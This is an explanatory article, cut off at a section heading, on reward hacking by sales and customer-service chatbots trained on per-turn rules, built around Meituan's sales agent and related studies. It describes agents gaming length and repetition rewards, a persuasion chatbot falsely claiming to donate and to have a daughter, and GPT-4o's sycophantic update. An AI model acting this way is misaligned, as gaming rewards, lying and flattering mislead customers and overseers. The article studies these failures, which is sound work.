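# Reward hacking by dialogue agents trained on per-turn conversational rules, and its cost to long-term business goals

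## How a sales chatbot is trained, and what its rules reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to increase a numerical score, called the reward. Reward hacking is a failure in which the model raises that score without serving the purpose people designed it for. Chatbots that sell products or handle customer service are vulnerable to a particular version of this problem because some companies score them on two timescales. These companies use simple rules to score each reply, for example on its length or how much it repeats earlier replies. They also score the whole conversation on a business result, such as a purchase, which is known only when the conversation ends. A chatbot can therefore score well on the rules by writing replies of the right length and tone, yet fail to sell anything.

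A *turn* is a customer message and the agent's reply to it, and a *session* is the whole conversation. A *turn rule* is a requirement on a single reply that a program can check immediately. The reply's score under the rule is a *turn reward*, which researchers call dense because every turn has one. The *session reward* is sparse because it is a single number, given at the end for how the conversation turned out. The *conversion rate* is the share of sessions that end in a sale or another action the business wants.

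*Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for outbound sales calls built at Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery and local-services company, and how it was trained. The agent is a convenient running example because the paper gives its reward formulas in enough detail to work through by hand. Six of the paper's eight authors work at Meituan, so this is a company's account of its own system.

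### From recorded calls to simulated customers

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a language model to imitate human salespeople. Developers adjust the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that a salesperson used in real conversations. The Meituan team used 31,000 anonymised sales dialogues, and the resulting model sounds like a salesperson.

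A fine-tuned chatbot may still not sell like a good salesperson. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, that fine-tuning works token by token on examples, whereas reinforcement learning works on whole responses and shows the model which ones are better and which to avoid. A fine-tuned model copies the typical next sentence in the recorded calls, including failed ones unless someone has filtered them out. This training does not connect an early question about the customer's business with a deal that closed eight turns later. Yang and colleagues go beyond fine-tuning for much the same reason. They think it conveys tone and style but often misses the planning over many turns that raises conversion.

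Reinforcement learning treats the conversation as a sequence of decisions. Liu (2025), in *Optimizing Conversational Product Recommendation via Reinforcement Learning*, a conceptual paper without experiments, lays out the standard form. The state is the dialogue so far and the action is the agent's next utterance. The customer's answer then produces a new state. Rewards may come at once, for continued engagement, or only with the purchase, and Liu warns that feedback in this setting is often sparse or noisy. The *policy* is the trained model seen as a rule for choosing the next reply. In symbols it is $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, the probability of reply $a_t$ given the history $s_t$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The Meituan team's stated objective is to find parameters that make this quantity as large as possible:

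$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r_{\text{turn}}^{(t)} + \gamma^T R_{\text{session}}\right]$$

This is the sum of all the turn rewards and the session reward at the final step $T$, averaged over many conversations. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards; at $\gamma = 1$, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives.

Learning by trial and error takes many conversations, and many of them will go badly. Yang and colleagues built a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the customer, because they say practising on real customers would carry operational risk and provide little feedback. They fine-tuned the simulator on 10,000 recorded online samples. In each session, it responds based on the dialogue so far and a fixed persona, such as a price-sensitive or sceptical buyer, which shapes how the simulated customer talks and makes decisions.

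In *IB-RL* (2026), for example, a prompt for testing an agent that makes car-sales calls instructs the model playing the customer to act as a normal person receiving a cold call, not as an assistant helping the agent to a conversion. The simulated customer may hang up, but it may not propose exchanging contacts before the agent does. It must also label its intention from a list of eleven that includes warming, stalling and raising an objection. These rules seem meant to keep the customer from agreeing out of politeness, a real danger when the customer is itself a chatbot. An agent trained on such agreeable customers would learn to sell to them rather than to real people, so any claim about sales depends heavily on the simulator's reliability.

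### Which replies become more likely

After a batch of simulated sessions, the training program has to turn rewards into changes to the model. The raw reward is a poor guide. An eager customer would have bought from almost anyone, and a sale to that customer is weak evidence that the replies were good. The program therefore works with the *advantage*, which is how much better a reply did than expected. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define it as

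$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t),$$

where $Q$ is the total reward to expect after giving reply $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $V$ is the total reward to expect from that situation if the policy behaves as it usually does. The update then follows the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction of parameter change that makes the reply more likely. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size. Many programs first *normalise* the advantages in a batch, rescaling them to mean zero and standard deviation one, so that the size of the update does not depend on the reward's scale. The Meituan team's main technical proposal is to normalise the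 advantages from turn rewards and session rewards separately.

Calculating the advantage requires an estimate of the expected reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), typically learns this estimate by training a value function alongside the policy. The value function takes the conversation so far and predicts the reward still to come. Suppose it predicts 0.20 for a sceptical restaurant owner. The agent explains the cancellation terms, the owner asks a follow-up question, and the prediction rises to 0.35. With no turn reward and $\gamma = 1$, the one-step estimate of the advantage, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, is 0.15, so the agent gets credit before anybody knows whether the owner will sign. Generalised advantage estimation, the method of the 2015 paper, blends such estimates over the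 turns that follow, using a weight $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ only the next step counts, which keeps noise low but passes on every error in the value function. At $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is the reward that actually followed minus the prediction, which avoids those errors but is much noisier. PPO also discourages large changes to the policy. It compares the probability of a reply under the new and old policies and removes the incentive to push their ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. The Meituan agent uses PPO with a further penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model it started as.

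Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value function. It was introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on teaching a model to solve mathematics problems, which drops the value function because a second large model takes up memory and is hard to train accurately when the reward arrives only at the last token. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the expected reward. The advantage of answer $i$ is $(r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, and every token in the answer gets that same number. For a sales agent, the natural group is a set of conversations with the same simulated customer. Suppose two of eight conversations end in a sale, with a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so every reply in the two successful conversations, even a clumsy one, gets an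 advantage of +1.73, and every reply in the other six gets −0.58. If all eight fail, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the group. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant with a reward after each step of reasoning, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step onwards. This variant can use per-turn rewards if conversational turns replace the reasoning steps.

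### Why designers score single replies

Both algorithms would run on the session reward alone, but that reward gives little information about individual replies. In the Meituan team's simulated tests, every model converted roughly one customer in four or five, after some nine to twelve turns. Most sessions therefore end without a sale, and the rest give credit to about ten replies at once. Lambert notes that estimates of future reward vary more where rewards are sparse, since most samples are zeros and ones. In 2015, Schulman and colleagues described the delay between an action and its effect as the credit assignment problem. They pointed out that noise grows with the length of the sequence because each action's effect mixes with the effects of earlier and later actions.

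Suppose one opening line sells to 20 per cent of customers and another to 25 per cent, a difference that would matter to a sales manager. If everything except the opening stays fixed, it takes about 560 conversations with each line for the measured gap to reach twice its standard error. Detecting the difference during training is harder because every later reply also varies.

A length score, by contrast, is available as soon as the agent replies, takes almost no computation and is always the same for the same text. Yang and colleagues chose hand-written rules for their turn rewards because such rules give stable, explicit signals that steady the training. Another reason to use rules is that some express things a company wants whether or not they help to sell. A customer who hears the same pitch three times may still buy, and a reward for sales alone would then reinforce the repetition along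 with everything else in the call.

### The Meituan agent's rewards in full

The turn reward has two parts, a length score and a gate that can replace it with a penalty:

$$r_{\text{turn}} = \begin{cases} \exp\left(-\dfrac{(\text{len} - 30)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) & \text{if the reply passes the gate} \\[2ex] -2 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

The length score is a bell curve with a peak of 1 at exactly 30 tokens, falling towards zero on either side. The spread $\sigma$ determines how quickly it falls. Thirty tokens is a sentence or two, about what one person says on the phone before letting the other speak.

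The gate checks two quantities. *Repetition* covers repeated tokens within the reply and overlap in wording with the previous three turns; its limit is 0.4. *Similarity* is the reply's cosine similarity to the closest match in a library of the company's standard sales scripts, where 1 means the two texts are identical by that measure; its limit is 0.85. Yang and colleagues added the gate to stop the agent from "hacking" the length reward with repetitive or rigidly scripted text.

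Under the printed condition, a reply passes if its repetition is at most 0.4 *or* its similarity is at most 0.85. A reply therefore fails only when it exceeds both limits, so the agent could recite a script word for word without penalty as long as it did not also repeat itself too much. That contradicts the stated purpose of the 0.85 limit, which is to penalise verbatim use of templates. The intended word was probably "and", but the preprint and the published version both use "or", and it is unclear which the training code used. The main text also lists "style and tone" among the turn rules, but the formulas contain no such term apart from the check against scripts.

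The session reward is

$$R_{\text{session}} = \alpha \cdot I(\text{conversion}) - \beta \cdot S_{\text{violation}}.$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the conversation converted and 0 if not. An *LLM judge*, a language model that scores conversations in place of a person, decides this by assessing whether the customer intends to buy. $S_{\text{violation}}$ adds up penalties for prohibited terms and false promises. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how much a conversion counts relative to violations, but the paper does not give their values. The compliance score in its results is 100 minus the violation score, and the models there average between 59 and 71, so their average violation scores are between 29 and 41. If training used the same scale with equal weights, a sale would add 1 point to the total, while violations would typically subtract 29 to 41.

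The paper also omits the spread $\sigma$ and gives conflicting discount settings. The main text uses $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$ for turn rewards, while the appendix lists 1.0 for both. Anyone rebuilding the agent would have to guess several of the numbers that determine how much a rule counts relative to a sale.

We can still calculate the turn reward for single replies if we assume a spread of $\sigma = 10$. If a restaurant owner asks what a promotion costs, one possible reply is "It costs 200 yuan a month, and you can cancel at any time before the next bill arrives." This reply has 20 tokens, counting each word and punctuation mark as one. Another reply, a sales pitch, has 30: "Thank you for your interest! Our promotion helps restaurants like yours reach more customers nearby, and many owners have already joined. May I tell you more?" We also assume that both replies have low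 repetition and that the pitch closely follows the script library, with a similarity of 0.92.

| Reply | Tokens | Length score | Turn reward with "or", as printed | Turn reward with "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the price | 20 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Recites the pitch | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 |

The price answer loses 0.39 for being ten tokens short. It would earn only 0.14 with $\sigma = 5$ and 0.88 with $\sigma = 20$. The pitch earns the full reward under the condition as printed, but receives the full penalty under the apparently intended condition. If the agent rewords the pitch, keeping it at 30 tokens, so that its similarity to the nearest script drops from 0.92 to 0.84, it earns 1.00 under either reading without telling the owner the price.

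## When following a conversational rule counts as reward hacking

The Meituan agent's reworded 30-token pitch is reward hacking in the ordinary sense, since it earns full marks without telling the restaurant owner the price. It is harder to classify an agent that keeps its replies short and natural, as the length rule intended, but sells less than it could have. The same is true of an agent that ignores the rule, explains the contract properly and makes the sale.

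### The formal definition, and why it covers too much

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed a formal definition. It compares two reward functions: a *proxy*, which training uses, and the *true reward*, which expresses what the designer wants. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average total that a policy $\pi$ earns under the proxy, and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average total under the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

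$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy and a true reward are hackable if changing from one policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Suppose one sales agent answers price questions directly, has an average length score of 0.61 and sells to 25 per cent of customers. Another recites a 30-token pitch, scores 1.00 and sells to 20 per cent. The length score and the conversion rate are hackable, because replacing the direct agent with the reciting one raises the length score and lowers the conversion rate.

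A proxy can leave things out and still be safe. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it never gives a higher score to a set of rooms that is worth less to the owner. If it rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0), even though it is worth less to the owner (1 versus 2). In this example, an omission is safe as long as everything left out is worth no more in total than any single thing kept in, whereas a length score leaves out nearly everything that matters to a sale.

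The paper's main theorem is more discouraging. It concerns any set of policies that includes all small adjustments to some policy's reply probabilities. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. The reason is that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F^{\pi}(s,a)\, R(s,a),$$

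where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the policy gives reply $a$ in situation $s$, with later times discounted. If two rewards rank the policies differently, some small shift in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. A set that includes every small adjustment must include a policy that makes this shift. A length score would therefore have to rank every possible sales agent exactly as the conversion rate does. A real network cannot represent every policy, so the theorem proves nothing about a particular chatbot, but it gives no reason to expect a safe rule.

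Hacking is easier to rule out when there are only a few policies to compare. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. A company choosing among five finished chatbots could check whether one that sells less ever gets a higher length score than one that sells more.

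"Hackable" is a poor label for sorting cases because it applies to almost every conversational rule. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. The definition is also symmetric, so two rewards count as hackable if some policy does very well on the true reward but badly on the proxy, even if training on the proxy would never find that policy.

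The definition is more useful when the set contains only two policies, the model before training and the model after it. If training has raised the proxy reward and lowered the true reward, hacking has occurred and is not just possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a similar pair in one of its proofs, comparing the policy that is best under the proxy with a reference policy.

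### Three failures, and two things that resemble them

A sales agent's "true reward" could mean either the purpose of the rule or the result of the session, and much of the confusion comes from mixing up the two. The purpose of the 30-token target, for example, is presumably to make the agent sound like a person on the phone.

An agent *hacks a rule* when training raises its score under the rule without making it serve the rule's purpose any better. In the strict sense of Skalse and colleagues, the agent must serve that purpose worse than before. In a milder form, it serves the purpose only as well as before. Both forms count as hacking, whether or not the agent makes the sale.

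*Crowding out* occurs when an agent follows the rule and serves the rule's purpose but makes fewer sales than it could have, because training effort goes to rewards that are easier to earn. Comparing the agent with the model before training can miss this loss, since sales may rise during training and still fall short of what was possible. The better comparison is with a model trained for just as long, on the same customers, without the per-turn reward.

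*Rule neglect* is the reverse. The session reward dominates, sales rise, and the agent stops following the turn rules.

| Pattern | Score under the rule | Purpose of the rule | Session result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking a rule | Rises | Not served | Rises or falls |
| Crowding out | Rises | Served | Lower than the same training would reach without the turn reward |
| Rule neglect | Falls or stays low | Usually not served | Rises |
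| Intended trade-off | Rises | Served | Lower, by an amount the designer accepted beforehand |
| Unstable training | Swings or collapses | Varies | Swings or collapses |

Crowding out and an intended trade-off can produce the same measurements, but in a trade-off the designer has accepted the loss in advance. Suppose a company wants its agent to state the cancellation terms with every price, runs a trial, and accepts that this will lower conversion by one percentage point. A fall from 24 to 23 per cent is then a trade-off, but a fall to 19 per cent includes four points that nobody agreed to. Without a figure set in advance, a company can describe almost any loss as an intended trade-off.

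In unstable training, unlike in reward hacking, the measured reward itself falls. Yang and colleagues use the term "reward hacking trap" for a sudden drop in compliance after step 35 of 70 in one of their comparison models, which was trained with REINFORCE++ on the sum of the rewards. They blame overfitting to local formatting rules. However, compliance is part of the session reward, so the drop shows only that training went wrong. To show hacking, they would also need evidence that the turn reward was rising at the time, but the curves they discuss are for conversion and compliance.

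*Hacking* is also used more broadly to include exploiting faults in the training environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes behaviour that exploits a flawed reward from behaviour that exploits a loosely constrained environment, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. An agent that writes a pitch to hit 30 tokens is exploiting the reward, while one that learns to sell to an unrealistically agreeable simulated customer is exploiting the environment. Rewriting the turn rules would not fix the second problem.

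### Rules that serve the sale and rules that stand on their own

Whether a broken rule matters depends on why the company has it. Some rules are a means to a sale. Meituan, for example, does not value a 30-token reply for its own sake. Other rules are requirements in their own right. A company that forbids false promises does not want its agent to make one even if it would close the deal. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask whether the company would still want the agent to follow the rule if breaking it won the sale and nobody complained.

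Whether a case counts as reward hacking can depend on whether the rule is a means to a business goal or a requirement in its own right. A limit on reply length is a means. If an agent exceeds it by spending 60 tokens explaining a contract and wins the customer, the company has lost nothing, unless short replies also protect something else, such as the customer's patience on the next call. A rule against promising discounts the agent cannot give is a requirement, so if the agent loses a customer by following it, the lost sale is a trade-off the company chose. A limit on repetition may be both, because repetition can put customers off buying and a company may also object to it for its own sake.

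A chatbot can violate a requirement that is missing from its reward and still score well on every measure. *Refine and Imitate* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a chatbot trained to persuade people to donate to the charity Save the Children. Replies that used a recognised persuasion strategy earned 3 points, and other acceptable replies earned 2. In one sample conversation, the chatbot falsely says that it donates to the charity itself and that it has a daughter. The paper highlights these lines as examples of the persuasive strategies "self-modeling" and "personal story". The user gave a dollar and rated the conversation 4 or 5 out of 5 on every scale. A company that requires honesty would have to count this conversation as a failure, despite the satisfactory reward and outcome.

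The Meituan agent's session reward includes a deduction for false promises. Its turn rules, on length, repetition and similarity to scripts, are mostly means to an end. The split between turn and session rewards therefore does not match the split between means and requirements. A deduction is also weaker than a prohibition, because if the weight on conversion is large enough, the reward for a sale exceeds the deduction for the false promise that produced it.

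### Length

*Higher Satisfaction, Lower Cost* (2025), a technical report on Meituan's customer-interaction systems, argues that open-ended dialogue allows too many different replies for simple hand-written rules to score each one precisely, so a model trained on those rules may optimise in the wrong direction. Its alternative is a reward model, a network trained on examples of preferred replies. However, reward models can also end up measuring the length of replies.

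Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gain from training came from longer outputs. They used models with seven billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards, and three sets of preference data: WebGPT (answers to general questions), Stack (answers to technical questions) and RLCD (multi-turn conversations with artificially generated preferences). On each set, they trained a reward model and then used PPO to train a fine-tuned language model against it. The outputs grew longer in all three cases. To separate out the effect of length, they sorted outputs into bands 20 tokens wide and compared outputs within the same band before and after training, so any gain inside a band had to come from something else.

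They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length,

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where $L$ is a target of 120 to 250 tokens, depending on the data. Like the Meituan length score, this peaks at 1 when the output hits the target and falls away on both sides. Language models playing the part of human judges compared the outputs with those of the starting model on 500 test items per dataset.

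| Data | Average tokens, before and after training on the reward model | Share of reward gain not due to length | Preferred to starting model: reward model | Preferred to starting model: length formula only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the rise in reward came from longer answers. This does not meet the strict definition of reward hacking, because the reward model was meant to produce answers that people prefer, and the judges did prefer the trained model's answers. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may favour long answers, but that probably does not fully explain the preference. When the team sampled eight WebGPT answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 per cent of comparisons.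 The model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent.

Of these experiments, the length formula is the closest to a turn rule, and its result is surprisingly favourable to such rules. Singhal and colleagues suspect this is because the training penalised drifting from the starting model. Padding and repetition would be very unlike that model's writing, so the easiest way to write more was to add description. Without the penalty, the win rates fell to 53 per cent on WebGPT and 51 per cent on RLCD. The Meituan agent has a similar penalty, but its target length is far shorter, and Singhal and colleagues did not judge their outputs by whether a customer bought something.

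The same study includes a training failure that could be mistaken for a trade-off. The team added a penalty for long outputs to the reward model's score. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward never rose during training, so training had failed rather than exchanged quality for brevity. On RLCD, the penalty cut the average output from 94 tokens to 72, but the judges preferred these outputs to those of the normally trained model only 44 per cent of the time.

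More recent work trains models on instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format, and rewards responses that comply. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, a test of constraints that models had not seen in training, and found that most models overfit to a small set of familiar ones. These models followed the familiar constraints, so they were not strictly hacking them, but they had not learned the general skill that the constraints were meant to teach.

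*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) scores constraint satisfaction and response quality separately, because a user who asks for a 50-word summary wants a good summary as well as the right length. It finds that models that satisfy more constraints tend to give lower-quality responses. This correlation could have many causes, since the models come from different companies. The paper's better evidence comes from OLMo 3, a family of openly released models. It compares three pairs of checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and in every pair the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints but gave worse responses.

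This fits the strict definition of hacking if the purpose of the reward is to make the model follow whole instructions. Someone who regards the word limit as a separate rule with its own purpose might call it crowding out instead, because the model keeps the limit and the answer suffers. Hacking is the better description here because the constraint reward stood in for instruction following as a whole but gave no credit for the substance of the answer. The pairs cannot rule out other influences, since anything else that changed during that stage of training could also have lowered quality. Still, this is the nearest parallel to the 30-token pitch that omits the price. It is unknown whether the Meituan agent behaves that way, since Yang and colleagues publish no figures for reply length.

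### Repetition

A limit on repetition exists so that each reply adds something. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, wrote this aim into a reward. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other and penalised each copy when its reply resembled its own previous one. If $h_i$ and $h_{i+1}$ are the network's numerical representations of two consecutive replies by the same speaker, the reward is

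$$r_2 = -\log \cos(h_i, h_{i+1}),$$

which shrinks as the replies become more alike. This term had a weight of 0.25. A term for replies that are easy to answer had another 0.25, and a term for coherence had 0.5.

Human judges preferred the resulting five-turn conversations to those of an earlier model 72 per cent of the time and liked them less 12 per cent of the time. But the error analysis found some conversations that looped. In one, the two speakers cycle through three lines: a question about the other's age, the answer "twelve" with a question about the other's name, and the answer "Daniel". Because they take turns, each speaker says all three lines before repeating one. The conversation therefore avoids the penalty for replies that resemble the speaker's previous one, even though it adds nothing new.

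The replies satisfy the rule but defeat its purpose, so they look like reward hacking, though it is less certain that training caused them. Li and colleagues attribute the circular conversations to the short conversation history that the model uses, and they do not report how often these occurred before and after training. Their main measure, the length of simulated conversations, fails to catch circular conversations, as the rule does. They counted turns until a speaker gave a stock dull reply or two consecutive replies by one speaker shared more than 80 per cent of their words. A conversation that repeated the same three lines would keep adding turns up to the limit, so circular conversations could account for some of the reported rise in average length from 3.40 turns to 4.48.

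They also found that the chatbot sometimes drifted to a less relevant topic, which they describe as a trade-off between relevance and repetition in the weights they chose. They knew about this tension, so the drift is closer to an intended trade-off than to hacking.

The donation chatbot used a stricter check. Shi and colleagues compared each candidate reply with every earlier sentence in the conversation, dividing the number of distinct words the two shared by the number of distinct words in either. A reply that scored 0.5 or more counted as repetition and received a reward of −2. They found that some replies broke this rule for good reason. For example, if a user asks to be reminded how to donate, the chatbot should repeat its earlier answer. The team added a procedure that allows a repeated statement when the user has asked for it, and a repeated question when the user has not yet answered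 it. Without such an exception, the chatbot could get a higher reward by dodging the user's question than by answering it.

In the test, each version of the system talked to 50 different people. The full version combined reinforcement learning, a filter that removed repetitive or inconsistent candidate replies, and a classifier that picked the most persuasive of the rest. Another version had the filter and the classifier but no reinforcement learning.

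| Measure | With reinforcement learning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates passing the filter | 84.4% | 85.3% |
| Users' rating for lack of repetition (out of 5) | 3.50 | 3.78 |
| Users' rating for persuasiveness (out of 5) | 2.98 | 2.72 |
| Share of users who donated | 61% | 72% |
| Average donation | $0.53 | $0.62 |

These results do not fit the pattern of turn rewards reducing donations, through either hacking or crowding out. Hacking requires a higher score under the rule, but the share of candidates passing the filter fell slightly. Crowding out requires an agent that serves the rule's purpose, but users found this one more repetitive. The gaps are also small for samples of this size. The difference in the share of donors is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

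The paper's clearest example of hacking is in an appendix. The team first tried rewarding replies that the persuasion classifier selected. The classifier agreed with a human expert 79.4 per cent of the time and tended to favour common sentences. The chatbot learned to produce common sentences constantly, so the team dropped the reward. They give no figures for this behaviour, but it matches the definition of reward hacking because, in their account, the chatbot earned more reward while producing less of the persuasion that the classifier was meant to recognise.

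The Meituan gate handles some of these problems better and others worse. It compares a reply with the previous three turns, so it could catch the three-line circle in Li's example, but not a four-line one. The more serious problem is the printed "or" between its two limits, 0.4 for repetition and 0.85 for similarity to the scripts. Because of that "or", the gate passes a reply that repeats an earlier one word for word, as long as the reply does not resemble a script. The table shows the turn reward for four 30-token replies with invented scores.

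| Reply | Repetition | Similarity to scripts | Reward with "or", as printed | Reward with "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | 0.1 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| Recites a script once | 0.1 | 0.92 | 1 | −2 |
| Repeats its own earlier wording | 0.9 | 0.30 | 1 | −2 |
| Repeats a script it has already recited | 0.9 | 0.92 | −2 | −2 |

An agent that gave the same unscripted 30-token reply ten times in a row would earn 10 points under the condition as printed. If the condition used "and" instead, the agent would earn 1 point for the first reply and lose 2 for each of the other nine, for a total of −17.

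The "or" may be a misprint, and the results do not show which version the team ran. Repetition between replies fell from 35.87 per cent in the fine-tuned model to 2.71 per cent in the final agent, so something discouraged it. Even the "or" version could have done this, because it penalises an agent for repeating scripts, and an agent that had learned from salespeople's calls may have repeated little else.

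Correcting the word to "and" would not make the gate safe, because the agent would lose 2 points for repeating a price to a customer who asked to hear it again. Shi and colleagues needed an exception for this case.

### Style

Style is harder to express as a rule, so designers often reward a sign of it. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on 14,232 recorded exchanges with people. They rewarded positive sentiment in the person's reply, the number of times the person typed "ha", and whether the chatbot asked a question, which they took as a sign of active listening. They noted that the chatbot could easily exploit this last reward, because it depends only on the chatbot's own words.

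One version of the chatbot, trained on the combined rewards without a penalty for departing from ordinary language, asked a question in every turn and used all 30 tokens available, producing sentences such as "where did you say to me?" People rated its quality at 1.87 out of 7, compared with between 2.33 and 2.60 for versions with the penalty. This is a clear case of hacking a rule, because the chatbot asked its questions but nobody would have felt listened to.

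The same rule did much better under different training. The team also trained eight chatbots, each on one reward plus the penalty, and added up people's ratings of each on five scales, for a maximum score of 35.

| Reward | Total rating | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment in the user's reply | 15.40 | ±1.49 |
| Asking questions | 14.71 | ±1.63 |
| Laughter from the user | 12.98 | ±1.60 |

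The reward for questions ranked second of the eight and had the highest fluency rating. Whether an agent hacks a rule therefore depends on the training as well as the rule's wording.

The chatbot trained on laughter ranked second to last. That alone does not make it a case of reward hacking, because the paper does not show that the chatbot made people laugh more. Jaques and colleagues describe laughter as extremely rare, so the chatbot may have had too little to learn from. The ranking is also uncertain because the margins of error overlap.

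According to a footnote in the paper, the chatbots trained by reinforcement learning drew more positive reactions from users than the original model did, but their quality ratings were no better. This is the mild form of reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it is meant to track does not. User sentiment is hard for a chatbot to fake because it depends on what the user types, but it was still an imperfect sign of a good conversation.

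OpenAI met a similar problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, though it involved feedback on individual replies rather than a written rule. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model's replies were geared towards pleasing users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

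The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI explained that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Some testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly off, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that good results in comparison tests with real users persuaded OpenAI to go ahead.

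This looks like hacking in the strict sense, because users' approval of single replies went up while the model became worse at what that approval was supposed to indicate. It also partly resembles crowding out, because the new reward reduced the influence of an older one. The evidence for the cause is weaker than the evidence for the behaviour. In a passage quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, OpenAI says the update included better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have caused the problem. The thumbs ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI does not isolate their effect.

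### When the outcome displaces the rule

Negotiation is a natural place to look for rule neglect because the result, unlike the conversation, is easy to score. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) supplied a widely used test, with 5,805 negotiation dialogues covering 2,236 scenarios and a reward function for training agents. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) uses the same reward and adds measures that would expose neglect. It reports the reward and the rate of agreement as signs of negotiating strength, and separately reports how closely the agent's language resembles human language and how varied its replies are. Measuring variety helps distinguish an agent that has found a new strategy from one that repeats dull replies and gives in to its opponent.

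An agent that won better deals in increasingly unnatural language would score higher on reward and lower on the language measures. That would be close to rule neglect, but neglect in the strict sense requires a turn rule that the agent could have earned points for following. If the reward covers only the deal, the designer has left that rule out and must add it before rebalancing the rewards can help.

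The Meituan agent has turn rules, and Yang and colleagues predict that it will neglect them if training simply adds the turn and session rewards. Their own comparison does not support this prediction for repetition, since the version trained on the simple sum repeated itself less than the final agent, both within and between replies.

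## Why rewards at every turn can outweigh a sale at the end

Yang and colleagues also warn of the opposite failure, in which the turn rewards dominate and the agent stops working towards the sale. They use the term *gradient dominance* for both. The gradient is the direction in which training changes the model's parameters, and a reward dominates when it determines most of that direction. The argument that turn rewards can win has three premises:

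1. Training makes a reply more likely when it brings more reward than expected, whether the reward comes from a rule or from a sale.
2. Some replies that help to win a sale score badly under the turn rules.
3. For those replies, the lost turn reward counts for more in training than the better chance of a sale.

If all three premises are true, training makes the helpful replies rarer. The last premise can be true for two reasons. The reward for a sale may be too small, so that even perfect training would produce an agent that gives up sales. Or the reward may be the right size, but the training program detects differences in turn reward much more easily than differences in the chance of a sale. A larger reward for sales solves the first problem but may not solve the second.

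Yang and colleagues did not publish several settings, including the number of conversations in a group, so the derivations below use figures invented for illustration. The exception is the conversion rate of 22 per cent, which is close to the rates in the Meituan tests.

### The price of an explanation

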